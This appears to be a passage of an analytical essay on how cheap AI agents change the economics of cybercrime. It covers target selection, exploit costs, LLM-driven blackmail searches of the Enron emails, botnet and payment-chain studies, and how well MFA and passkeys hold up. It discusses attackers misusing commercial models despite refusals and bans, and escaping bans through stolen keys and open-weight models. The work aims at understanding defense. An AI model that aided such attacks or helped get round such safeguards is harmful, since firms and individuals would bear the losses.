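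An exponent α of about 1 is plausible, though the evidence is rough. If American wealth followed a power law exactly, and 2% of people had above-average wealth, α would be just over 1. In NetDiligence (2025), a study of insurance claims, large companies made up 2% of the data but more than half of the costs, which would imply an α of about 1.2. But these costs are victims' losses, and criminals received only part of them.

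Small firms may also be more attractive targets than their revenue suggests. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyzed almost 70,000 American insurance claims. Among claims with a recorded loss, the median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for firms with revenue over $250 million. Each of the larger firms had more than ten times the revenue of any of the smaller ones, but their median loss was only about seven times as high. If the amounts criminals take follow the same pattern, m is larger for small firms.

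Payments to attackers made up 29% of small firms' known losses. At that share, the median loss would include about $11,000 for the attacker, enough to pay for 220 break-ins at $50 each. Attackers probably earn far less from most break-ins, since these figures come from cases serious enough to lead to an insurance payout.

### How much to spend on each target

The analysis so far has treated p as fixed, but an attacker can raise it by spending more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents' success on a set of hacking challenges rose steadily with spending.

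Suppose a short attempt costs $4 and succeeds 8% of the time, while a long one costs $40 and succeeds 20% of the time. The average cost per success is $50 for short attempts and $200 for long ones. If a successful attack brings in $200, a short attempt earns $12 on average and a long one only breaks even. If it brings in $1,000, a short attempt earns $76 on average and a long one earns $160. The two are equally profitable when a successful attack brings in $300.

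An attacker with these choices would make short attempts against poor targets and long ones against rich targets. A small firm might therefore face many more attacks than before, but not the most persistent ones.

Cheap attempts also make it harder for a defense to remove the profit. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the condition for this, assuming that every attempt the defense doesn't stop succeeds. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026)'s model, the attacker loses money if the share of attempts stopped is greater than:

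1 − c/(m·V)

If a successful attack brings in $5,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, defenders have to stop more than 80% of attempts to make attacks unprofitable. If each attempt costs $4, they have to stop more than 99.92%.

### Research for a few cents

A human attacker had to find signs that were far more common among viable targets than among others, by a factor of at least T/d. Herley assumed that looking for these signs cost little compared with attacking. That was reasonable for signs such as an address or an occupation, but reading a firm's website and working out what it might pay took a person's time.

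In the earlier example, 100 of a million firms are viable targets that would each bring in $1,000, and an attempt costs $50. If researching every firm lets the attacker pick out 90 of the viable ones but also leads them to select 1,000 others wrongly, attacking all 1,090 costs $54,500 and brings in $90,000. That leaves $35,500 to pay for the research, which costs $5 million if a person spends ten minutes on each firm at $30 an hour.

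An agent would have to research each firm for less than 3.6 cents. At $8 per million input tokens, that buys about 4,400 tokens, perhaps a page or two of a website. A much cheaper model could read far more for the same money. If an attempt cost $4 instead of $50, the attacks would cost $4,360, and the attacker could spend up to 8.6 cents researching each firm. The attacker could also tolerate less accurate selection, because T/d would fall from 500 to 40.

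Research this cheap makes targeted attacks partly scalable. The Cairn hacker's automated check for working shops was a simple version of it.

### Flaws in little-used software

Agents also reduce the fixed cost of writing an exploit. The work-averse model therefore predicts that criminals will use more flaws and start using new ones sooner, because each exploit needs fewer victims to recover its cost. If an exploit costs F and each victim brings in g, the attacker needs F/g victims to break even. If each victim brings in 50 cents, a $1,000 exploit needs 2,000 victims and a $50 exploit needs 100.

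Carlini and colleagues expect falling costs to expose software that human attackers ignored because it had so few users. In 2025, they tested this on 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of all 200 for $270 and reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19 of these, including three they rated as high severity.

One of the extensions downloaded its settings from a web address whose registration had expired. Anyone could have registered the address and sent malicious settings to every user. The researchers wrote to the developers of the flawed extensions, but only one replied and fixed the problem. Slow repairs make an exploit more valuable because it keeps working longer.

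The model's fee comes to $90 per serious flaw. If a serious flaw affected 1,000 people, an attacker would need to earn 9 cents from each person to cover the fee. But the model couldn't show that its reports were correct, so the researchers checked all 54 by hand. If each check took half an hour at $60 an hour, the checking would cost $1,620. That would raise the cost of each serious flaw to $630, or 63 cents per person, not counting the work of writing an exploit.

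Carlini and colleagues judged the attack unprofitable at 2025 prices. They noted that companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of only $501 for flaws of this kind. Since then, agents have become much better at the step that failed. Heelan's agents wrote exploits and tested them automatically, and Quantro Security put the median computing cost of a verified exploit at $2.83. If checking each of the 54 reports cost that much, a serious flaw would cost about $141, or 14 cents per user. This is only a rough guess, because extensions differ from the programs in both studies.

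Criminals seem to be using software flaws more. Verizon (2026) reports that flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches, up 55% in a year. A few popular flaws could account for the whole increase, so it doesn't prove that criminals are using a wider range of them. The agent-run campaigns of 2026 can't have caused the increase, because the data covers only breaches from October 2024 to November 2025 (Verizon, 2026).

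### A different demand for each victim

Carlini and colleagues also argue that language models could increase m, the share of a victim's value that the attacker can extract. Attackers using ordinary ransomware make the same threat to everyone, including people who have less reason to pay because they have backups or keep their files online. A language model could read a victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

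To test this, the researchers sorted the Enron emails into 150 collections, one per employee, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe everyone each employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a coworker, without being prompted to look for one. A cheap model had been enough to search for passwords, but of the models they tried, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find the affair reliably. Running it on all the emails would cost several thousand dollars.

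At $20 per mailbox, the attacker would spend $3,000 in total and find one affair. The attack would be profitable only if the victim paid more than $3,000, and nobody knows whether he would have paid anything.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacks were too expensive to use widely, but expect falling prices to change that. They note that GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch, and better at finding passwords. A similar fall would cut the cost of the blackmail search from $3,000 to $30, or 20 cents per mailbox. Finding a password is much easier than understanding a relationship from hundreds of emails, but AISI's comparison of DeepSeek's model with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks suggests that harder tasks get cheaper too.

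The other experiments had mixed results:

| Test | What the model did | What could prevent a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 680 Enron phone calls and meetings | Found three incriminating conversations for up to $15 | Someone has to pay to keep them secret |
| One million images from the web | Flagged 210, of which 12 contained real financial information, at about a cent per image | Each useful image cost over $800 to find |
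| 83,741 pages of scanned government files | Found 708 genuine Social Security numbers, compared with 142 for older tools | The attacker has to sell or misuse the numbers |
| A bank's website | Filled in a $500 transfer for about $3 | The bank asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients |
| Five web applications | Altered all five to record users' passwords | The attacker has to control the server already |

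The web images and government files were already public. In the other tests, the researchers gave the model the kind of data or access that an attacker would first have to steal. The tests are good evidence that a model can search unfamiliar data and operate unfamiliar software without a person writing new code for each victim. They didn't measure p, the chance of getting in, or what a victim would pay. The claim that these attacks will become profitable is an extrapolation from falling prices.

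If it is right, agents lower the threshold both by cutting the cost per success and by raising m, the share of a target's value that the attacker collects. Suppose the cost per success falls from $5,000 to $50 and a tailored demand raises m from 10% to 20%. The lowest value worth attacking then falls from $50,000 to $250, a factor of 200, compared with 100 from the lower cost alone.

### Why criminals might not switch

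Criminals may not adopt an attack even if it looks profitable. They might avoid AI agents, for example, because agents are unpredictable and a real intrusion requires stealth and discipline. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* responds to this objection by arguing that many phishing kits and exploit tools were also unreliable at first, but made money when criminals used them on enough targets. Agents can also change the economics by doing only part of an attack.

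Established gangs may have little to gain from AI agents. Lauren Winchester, who runs cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, told Hinton (2026) in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* that most ransomware groups haven't needed AI to find new ways in, because vulnerable remote-access systems and cheap access from brokers still work. A gang that can buy access to a network for a few hundred dollars won't save much by using an agent instead. Someone who could never have broken into 100 shops by hand has much more to gain.

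Being able to buy skill cheaply could also lead criminals to shift some attacks toward larger firms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this "target uplift", meaning that a criminal who used to attack small firms becomes able to attack richer, better defended ones. In the model, p rises for large targets while c falls for small ones. The average victim size could therefore stay the same even as firms of every size suffered more attacks.

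### Are smaller firms being attacked more?

Irregular predicts that cheaper attacks will pull smaller organizations "into range". The best available test is how often firms of different sizes make insurance claims. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the number of claims per 100 policies:

| Region and size of firm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, small | 1.21 | 1.39 | +15% |
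| US, medium | 6.02 | 5.22 | −13% |
| US, large | 15.16 | 9.95 | −34% |
| Europe and UK, small | 0.85 | 1.58 | +86% |
| Europe and UK, medium | 1.98 | 1.51 | −24% |
| Europe and UK, large | 2.31 | 1.75 | −24% |
| Australia and New Zealand, small | 0.28 | 0.29 | +4% |
| Australia and New Zealand, medium | 1.68 | 1.34 | −20% |
| Australia and New Zealand, large | 12.98 | 14.22 | +10% |

In the United States and Europe, claims moved toward small firms, as the model predicts. In 2024, a large European firm was 2.7 times as likely to claim as a small one, but by 2025 the two were almost equally likely. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) interprets the rise in claims among small European firms as a sign that criminals are targeting them more.

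That reading warrants caution. The European rate for small firms had been falling for years, and the 86% rise only brought it back to roughly its 2020 level, before AI agents could carry out break-ins. Small American firms still claim much less often than they did in 2020. Chubb's figures also include claims unrelated to hacking, such as lawsuits over website tracking. The lower rates among larger firms may be due to better detection, which Chubb credits partly to AI.

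Criminals also attack small firms without setting out to target them. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) quotes Verizon's finding that many attacks on small businesses are opportunistic. Attackers hit these firms more for their leaked passwords or unpatched equipment than for their revenue. Scripts were already finding such weaknesses at almost no cost per firm.

Large firms still file cyber insurance claims more often than small ones in most of the data. Coalition (2026), an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders, reports that businesses with revenue above $100 million claimed five times as often as smaller ones in 2025. Large firms have many more employees to deceive and computers to attack, so this gap may overstate how much criminals prefer them. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*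 (2026) reports that Coalition's claim rate across businesses of all sizes rose by only 3%, to 1.54%.

American regulators' figures for 2025 don't show a general surge either. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that claims rose by 20% and policies by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. If most of the new customers were small firms, which claim less often, the average could have fallen even as small firms' own claim rate rose.

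Many of the small firms that an agent can now profitably attack don't appear in any of these figures, because they have no cyber insurance and so file no claims. Claims Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) reports that small firms have been slow to buy it. Those that do may also have better security than the rest, since insurers ask about security before selling a policy.

All of these claims data end in 2025. The 2026 data count the victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites, but don't show whether the victims are getting smaller. *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler counted 7,366 victims between April 2025 and March 2026, 3% fewer than in the previous year. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that another company, GuidePoint,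 counted a record 2,760 in the third quarter of 2026. That is 50% more than Zscaler's quarterly average, though the two companies may count differently.

Even a real increase in named victims might not mean more attacks, because gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. The share of GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year. If the same happened among all victims, the share who didn't pay would have risen from 50% to 79%, and the gangs' lists would have grown by 58% with no increase in attacks. GuidePoint's figure comes from only 29 cases, so the true effect could be much smaller.

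## What still limits attackers' profits when attempts are cheap?

Botnets made it almost free to send one more email or infect one more computer, years before anyone used AI agents for crime. Their operators still had to find customers, get past filters and collect payments. Around 2010, researchers infiltrated several of these businesses and measured what they earned.

### What 350 million emails earned

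For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how often spam leads to a sale. Storm's operators used some infected computers to relay orders to others. The researchers ran eight relays themselves and changed the links in the emails that passed through so that they led to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no money but counted everyone who reached the purchase page.

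In 26 days, a pharmacy spam campaign of almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. The earlier comparison between a bulk spammer and a targeted attacker used this campaign and assumed that it broke even. But a spammer who hired somebody else's botnet would have lost heavily, because sending the emails would have cost about $28,000, at a little under $80 per million, and the pharmacy would have kept roughly half of the sales revenue. Kanich and colleagues calculated that the price of sending would have to fall to a twentieth of that level before such a spammer could make money. They suspected that the Storm botnet's operators were advertising the drugs themselves, and so paid little more than the wages of two or three good programmers.

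The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic. If the rest produced sales at the same rate, the pharmacy emails would have brought in about $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share. That estimate rests on only 28 purchases, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about $2.3 million to $5 million. The researchers also warn strongly against applying their results to other spam.

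Filters stopped most of the emails. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox.

Sending spam later became much cheaper. Gizmodo's *Inside the big business of spam botnets* reports that the operators of another botnet, Cutwail, charged $100–500 per million emails but offered 100 million a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.33 per million. At that bulk rate, sending Storm's 350 million emails would have cost about $1,170. The spammer's half of the sales would have been about $1,370, leaving a profit of about $200.

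Most of Cutwail's customers probably paid bulk rates. *The Underground Economy of Spam* examined records from several of the botnet's control servers, which showed 1.7 trillion emails between June 2009 and August 2010. It estimates the operators' profit at $1.7–4.2 million, or only $1–2.50 per million emails.

### What a hijacked computer was worth

Criminals could pay others to infect computers for them. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues) examined four services that installed customers' malicious software on other people's machines. The researchers used programs that imitated the services' own software to collect over a million files the services were distributing in 2010 and 2011. At least 12 of the 20 most common families of malicious software spread through such services.

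The services charged $100–180 per thousand computers in the most popular countries, such as the United States and Britain, and as little as $7–8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. An American computer therefore cost 10–18 cents. If criminals could have reliably made several dollars from each computer, competition among buyers should have pushed the price much higher.

These prices also help explain why botnets are hard to shut down for good. An operator who lost 100,000 American machines could replace them for $10,000–18,000. Caballero and colleagues say operators could afford to rebuild from nothing after a determined takedown. Supply seems plentiful today too, since the residential proxies described earlier have become cheaper even as Google has tried to shut down some networks.

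Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. The most detailed study he found put all spammers' combined revenue at tens of millions of dollars a year. By 2008, companies were already spending billions on protection against spam, far more than spammers earned.

### Three banks

Spammers who sold goods also needed a bank that would accept their customers' card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They traced the payments for 76 orders, which only 13 banks had handled. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by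 the amount of spam advertising each seller.

A spammer could replace a blocked web address for about a dollar and find a new server almost at once, but replacing a bank took much longer. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open an account for this kind of business in less than five days, and many banks refused such customers altogether. The researchers therefore proposed that Western banks refuse to pay the few banks that served spammers.

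Card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tried something similar. They bought goods from a suspicious site, traced the bank that took the payment, and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales operations for two years by regularly placing orders with them. The table shows what happened after a seller stopped using one of the merchant accounts through which it took card payments.

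| Next order | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Went through a different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |
| Number of accounts | 44 | 16 | 141 | 32 |

The complaints badly damaged the trade in pirated software. Brand owners targeted every seller and complained again whenever one found a new bank. In late 2011, one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the programs selling such software had closed.

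Online pharmacies that lost a bank account after a complaint mostly moved to another bank, and they were no more likely to stop selling than when an account closed for other reasons. The move still hurt them, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced out could lose more than $1 million. Some pharmacies began demanding photo identification from new customers to keep investigators out. One person who advertised for them complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

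Payment companies that served these sellers also adapted. McCoy (2016) describes how they built systems to reject investigators' test purchases while accepting real orders, and shared lists of suspected investigators with one another. The banks remained a weak point in the business only as long as somebody kept paying for test purchases and filing complaints.

### When one step becomes cheap

The Golden Gate Institute argues that automating one step of an attack moves the bottleneck to another. Even a simple phishing attack involves finding targets, persuading them, using their passwords to get into a system, and laundering the proceeds. If AI writes the emails, the attacker may run out of suitable targets or of skilled staff to use the passwords. Automating a step that was already cheap has little effect.

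Suppose that agents reduce the cost of a successful break-in from $5,000 to $50, but turning each one into money still costs $1,000. The total falls from $6,000 to $1,050. That is less than a sixfold reduction, although the break-in itself became 100 times cheaper. If break-ins made up a share s of the original cost and become k times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

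With s at five-sixths and k at 100, the factor is 5.7. Even if break-ins cost nothing, it could never exceed 6.

The extra $1,000 greatly reduces the number of firms that cheaper agents make worth attacking. In the earlier example of a million firms with α equal to 1, cutting the cost from $5,000 to $50 made all of them worth attacking. With the extra $1,000, the same cut raises the number only from about 8,300 to 47,600.

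As break-ins get cheaper, attackers can profit from less valuable victims. Work that costs about the same for every victim, such as negotiating a ransom or searching through stolen files, slows this change, but a percentage fee does not. If money launderers take 40% of whatever an attacker steals, the attacker needs richer victims than it would without the fee, but making break-ins 100 times cheaper still cuts the lowest value worth attacking 100-fold.

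A shortage of people can also limit attackers' profits. If a gang can negotiate with only ten victims a month, cheap break-ins won't let it extort 100. But its income still rises if it breaks into 100 firms, extorts the ten richest and sells access to the rest.

### Moving stolen money

Theft from bank accounts depends on money mules. Herley says a gang can use a mule only once or twice before the bank starts reversing the transfers. Emptying 1,000 accounts therefore takes at least 500 mules. Stolen bank logins reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which makes sense if most buyers couldn't get the money out.

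Access to other kinds of account can be harder still to turn into money. Hackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Matt Honan's online accounts and erased several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone after his bank accounts, but Herley thinks they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried to make money from the access they had.

AI agents could write job advertisements for money mules and reply to applicants. But each mule must still be a person with a bank account, and banks can close the account after the first complaint. The agent-run campaigns described earlier provide no evidence that agents have made mules easier to find.

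Cryptocurrency has loosened this limit far more than agents have. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so someone who steals coins or collects a ransom in them doesn't need a money mule to make the transfer final. The thief may still have to exchange the coins for ordinary money without being identified, and anyone can follow most cryptocurrency payments on a public record. Ransomware gangs relied on these payments well before agents could break into computer systems.

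### Victims who don't pay

Attackers also need victims who are willing to pay a ransom. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P operates. The gang buys an exploit for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, in software that many companies use to store or transfer files. It steals as much data as possible before anyone notices, then threatens to publish each company's files unless that company pays.

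In CL0P's first such campaign, in early 2021, the exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware, estimates that about a quarter of the 100 or more affected organizations paid, and that the gang earned tens of millions of dollars. If the exploit cost $300,000 and the payments came to $20 million, the gang's profit was $19.7 million. A free exploit would have raised that profit by only 1.5%. If just 5% of the victims had paid, it would have fallen to $3.7 million.

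In 2021, many victims couldn't tell what the thieves had taken and saw payment as a practical way to end the problem. By the time CL0P ran its fifth campaign of this kind in late 2025, the method was becoming less effective, according to Coveware.

Clients of the security company GuidePoint have also become more likely to refuse to pay. The share who paid fell from 50% to 21% in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, according to Hinton. Counting the victims who paid nothing, the attackers' average income per victim fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. GuidePoint handled 61% more cases than a year earlier, but its clients paid about 11% less in total.

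Only about six clients paid in the latest quarter, so one more or one fewer would change these figures a lot. GuidePoint also says it tends to see severe cases, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, so the share of all victims who pay may be lower than the share of its clients who do.

The security company Check Point reports a similar trend. It counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, with more gangs active and fewer victims paying (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several well-known organizations refused very large demands.

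Refusals to pay matter most when each victim takes a lot of work. Suppose handling a victim costs $1,000, whether or not they pay, and each victim who pays hands over $10,000. A gang that spends $5,000 on each break-in then needs 60% of its victims to pay to break even, while a gang that spends $50 needs only 10.5%. At GuidePoint's 21% payment rate, the first gang would lose an average of $3,900 per victim and the second would make $1,050. So today's payment rates may not protect small firms from a gang that uses agents, even though they would have made the same attacks unprofitable for people.

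Some gangs look for victims who have more to lose from a leak. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior law firm partners that several groups are reading partners' profiles on firm websites and preparing personal emails and phone calls. The groups want the files on the partner's own laptop and don't need to break into the firm's network. Coveware expects most of the 100 largest American law firms to be affected. It doesn't say that the groups are using AI, but agents already do this kind of research and writing cheaply.

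### Too many attackers, and too much attention

When many criminals exploit the same flaw, they run out of victims. One expert on the Golden Gate Institute's panel says ransomware attacks surge when an easy exploit appears. Gangs scan the internet for vulnerable organizations, and after a couple of weeks they have "used up" all of them. The attacks then subside until the next easy exploit. Agents can attack the available victims faster, but that doesn't create more of them. To keep growing, attackers would need agents to find new flaws or reach targets that earlier attackers had ignored.

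Even when criminals can share a victim, they interfere with one another. The botnet operators in Caballero and colleagues' study earned more by installing several customers' software on the same computer. But each added program made the owner more likely to notice a problem and clean the machine, and all the customers then lost access to it.

Cheap tools also attract more criminals. According to Davison, the ten largest ransomware groups now account for less than half of observed activity. If 100 victims a month are willing to pay, ten gangs competing for them would each collect from ten on average, while 50 gangs would each collect from two. At low enough costs, new gangs could keep joining until most of them earned almost nothing, even as victims faced more attacks.

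A larger attack is also easier to notice. Kanich and colleagues compared Storm's infected computers with a widely used blocklist of machines that send spam. Of the computers that sent reports back to the operators, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half.

Storm's software slightly varied the wording of each email, which could get the emails past filters that looked for a particular message but not past a blocklist of the machines that sent them. Agents can vary an attack much more thoroughly, but an agent that tries thousands of sites from the same IP addresses may still be detected, even if every attempt is different. Attackers can spread their attempts across rented home internet connections at a small cost at current prices.

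The risk of arrest also grows with the number of victims. If each victim adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that the police will identify the attacker, the total risk is about 1% after 100 victims and about 63% after 10,000. Cheaper tokens don't reduce that risk, and agents' mistakes may increase it. For example, one agent described earlier published its operator's files on the open internet.

Criminals seem wary of provoking the authorities. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologized after one of its partners attacked a children's hospital. But fear of arrest does little to restrain people in countries that won't prosecute them. The institute also warns that AI could give serious hacking abilities to people who care less about the consequences.

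### Access to models

An agent is useful to a criminal only if its model carries out the criminal's requests. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse criminal requests and can close the accounts of customers they catch. But attackers used both companies' models in the campaigns against the Mexican government and 14 companies, so these measures don't reliably stop criminals from using the models.

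The sooner an attacker's account is banned, the more the ban adds to the cost of each attempt. If a replacement account costs $20 and lasts for 50 attempts, bans add 40 cents per attempt. If it lasts for only two, they add $10, more than twice what the Cairn hacker paid per attempt. Stolen access keys weaken this defense because they let the attacker use a model through somebody else's account. The owner then pays for the tokens and may get banned instead of the attacker.

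Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model, which its maker can't take back once people have downloaded it. Running a large one requires powerful hardware, which attackers can buy or rent. A rental company can also refuse to serve them, but they can go to another one or use hijacked machines, as the experimental worm did.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only a few months, so refusals and bans don't keep a given level of ability from attackers for long. Refusals and bans matter most for long attacks, where open-weight models are still far behind. Of the limits on attackers, the evidence of loosening is clearest for restrictions on model access.

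### How much of the cash-out can agents do?

Agents may also reduce the $1,000 of work on each victim. If that work cost $10, the gang that spends $50 on each break-in would break even when 0.6% of its victims paid $10,000, down from 10.5%. The Golden Gate Institute expects the largest effects when AI makes all of an attack's limiting steps cheaper at the same time.

There is good evidence that models can sort stolen data, from Carlini and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails and from the attack on the Mexican government.

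The evidence on negotiation is much weaker. The Ransomware 3.0 tests didn't cover it. Language models can hold a conversation by email, so a gang could use them to handle most of the routine messages. It is unknown whether victims would pay as much when negotiating with a model as with an experienced extortionist. Cheap negotiation also can't make a company pay if the company has working backups and has decided that a promise to delete stolen files is worthless.

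The forged Mexican tax certificates and Carlini and colleagues' test on a bank's website showed that models can also do some of the work of fraud. In both cases, the remaining obstacle was a check by someone else.

### Attackers who don't need to be paid

Spies and saboteurs avoid most of these limits. As Herley points out, an attacker who wants a file or control of a server has succeeded once they get it. They don't need to recruit money mules, get transfers past banks or persuade victims to pay, so in the example above, a spy's cost per break-in would fall by the full factor of 100, from $5,000 to $50.

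Large states don't necessarily gain the most from cheap agents. A panelist quoted by the Golden Gate Institute says these states can already attack infrastructure at little cost without AI. They generally lack intelligence about the target, such as how a particular power station works and when an attack would be useful. They may also hold back because their own infrastructure is just as vulnerable to retaliation.

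Small states and political groups could gain more. Another panelist notes that many small nations can't match the hacking abilities of today's criminal gangs. An agent that costs $50 per break-in could supply some of the skill they lack, and they wouldn't need to turn the results into money.

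## Which defenses hold however many attempts are made?

Making it harder to cash out doesn't stop spies, and a criminal who breaks in but earns nothing still damages the firm. The firm therefore needs to keep attackers out, even though an attacker who pays $4 per attempt can try many times.

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

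1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Cost at $4 each | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 63% | 10% | 0% |
| 10,000 | $40,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 0% |

A defense that closes a route altogether holds however many attempts are made by that route. One that stops 99.9% of attempts gives an attacker who makes 1,000 of them a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That was good enough for most firms when each attempt took a skilled person two hours, since 1,000 attempts at $60 an hour would have cost $120,000. With agents they cost $4,000, and stopping 99.99% of attempts instead only raises the cost of the same 63% chance to $40,000.

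### When attempts aren't independent

Real attempts on the same firm tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose one firm in ten has a forgotten test server that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding, and the other nine have nothing to find. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1%. But if attackers make 1,000 attempts on every firm, they get into practically all the firms with a forgotten server and none of the others, which is about 10% of firms instead of the 63% in the table.

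A firm can't count on staying among the safe nine-tenths, because its systems change. An employee sets up a new server, or a researcher discloses a flaw in a program the firm uses, and attempts that used to fail start to work. An attacker who can afford to come back every week is more likely to try while the firm is vulnerable. Agents may also learn from failed attempts, which raises p, though defenders can learn from them too and lower p by fixing whatever the attacker was probing.

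Some defenses limit the number of attempts. If a site locks an account after three wrong passwords and each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, the attacker has only a 0.3% chance of getting in. But three guesses at each of 1,000 employees' accounts give a 95% chance of getting into at least one. A strict limit also lets anybody lock the owner out of an account by guessing wrong on purpose.

### What a second proof of identity stops

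Large technology companies can watch attackers try to use stolen passwords, so there is good evidence on how often a second proof of identity stops them. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in 2018. When a login looks suspicious, Google presents a "challenge", such as a request for a code sent to the owner's phone. The sample included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who targeted particular people. The table shows the share of challenges attackers didn't pass.

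| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Give the recovery email address on file | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approve a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Use a security key | 100% | 100% | Stopped both attempts |

The figures for targeted attackers are imprecise, especially in the first two rows, which have margins of error of 20 points or more.

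Bots failed every challenge that required the owner's phone. Phishers and targeted attackers sometimes passed, probably by tricking the owner into helping. AI agents could give everybody the sort of attention that the targeted attackers gave to the owners of 214 accounts, so the results for targeted attackers may be a better guide to agents than the results for bots.

If a phone prompt stops 90% of targeted attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. In the study, attackers who succeeded faced between one and nine challenges, and some who failed faced as many as 12 before giving up.

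The percentages overstate how many attackers the challenges defeated, because they count attackers who left or asked for a different challenge as failures. When Google asked for the phone number on file, phishers failed 26% of the time, but those who gave an answer were wrong only 8% of the time. For the recovery email address, the figures were 68% and 30%. Some attackers may have been using bots only to check whether a password worked, not to answer a challenge.

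Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of business accounts, estimated that between April and September 2022 attackers took over about 1% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. The study extrapolated from suspicious logins that specialists had reviewed by hand.

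They also found 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. The failure rate was 1.66% when the second proof was a text-message code and about 1% when it was an app.

An overall failure rate of 1.44% is low for one account but not for a company. If attackers have the passwords of 100 employees who all use MFA, and each account independently has a 1.44% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 77%.

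### Passkeys and the ways around them

A passkey or physical security key can stop login phishing completely. The user's device holds a secret key and uses it to sign a message from the site, but only if the browser is at the address where the user registered the key. A fake site gets nothing it can use, and the user has no code to read out to a caller, so sending the same person 100 phishing messages doesn't help the attacker.

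The case for passkeys rests more on their design than on data. Security keys stopped every attack in Google's study, but the sample was so small that the true share of phishing attacks they block could be as low as 72%.

An attacker may also be able to use an account without a password or passkey by copying the user's session cookie. A site stores this cookie in the browser after a user signs in so that they don't have to sign in again. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, says attackers exploit flaws in firewalls and remote-access equipment to steal session data. It also describes attackers who register their own devices as a victim's second proof of identity.

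The hacker Unit 42 investigated searched data stolen from a Citrix product for session cookies. Deepwatch, a security company, writes that the hacker got past MFA this way, but Unit 42 reports only that the search suggested the hacker intended to. Deepwatch recommends tying each session to a secret key on the user's device, so that a copied cookie won't work on another machine.

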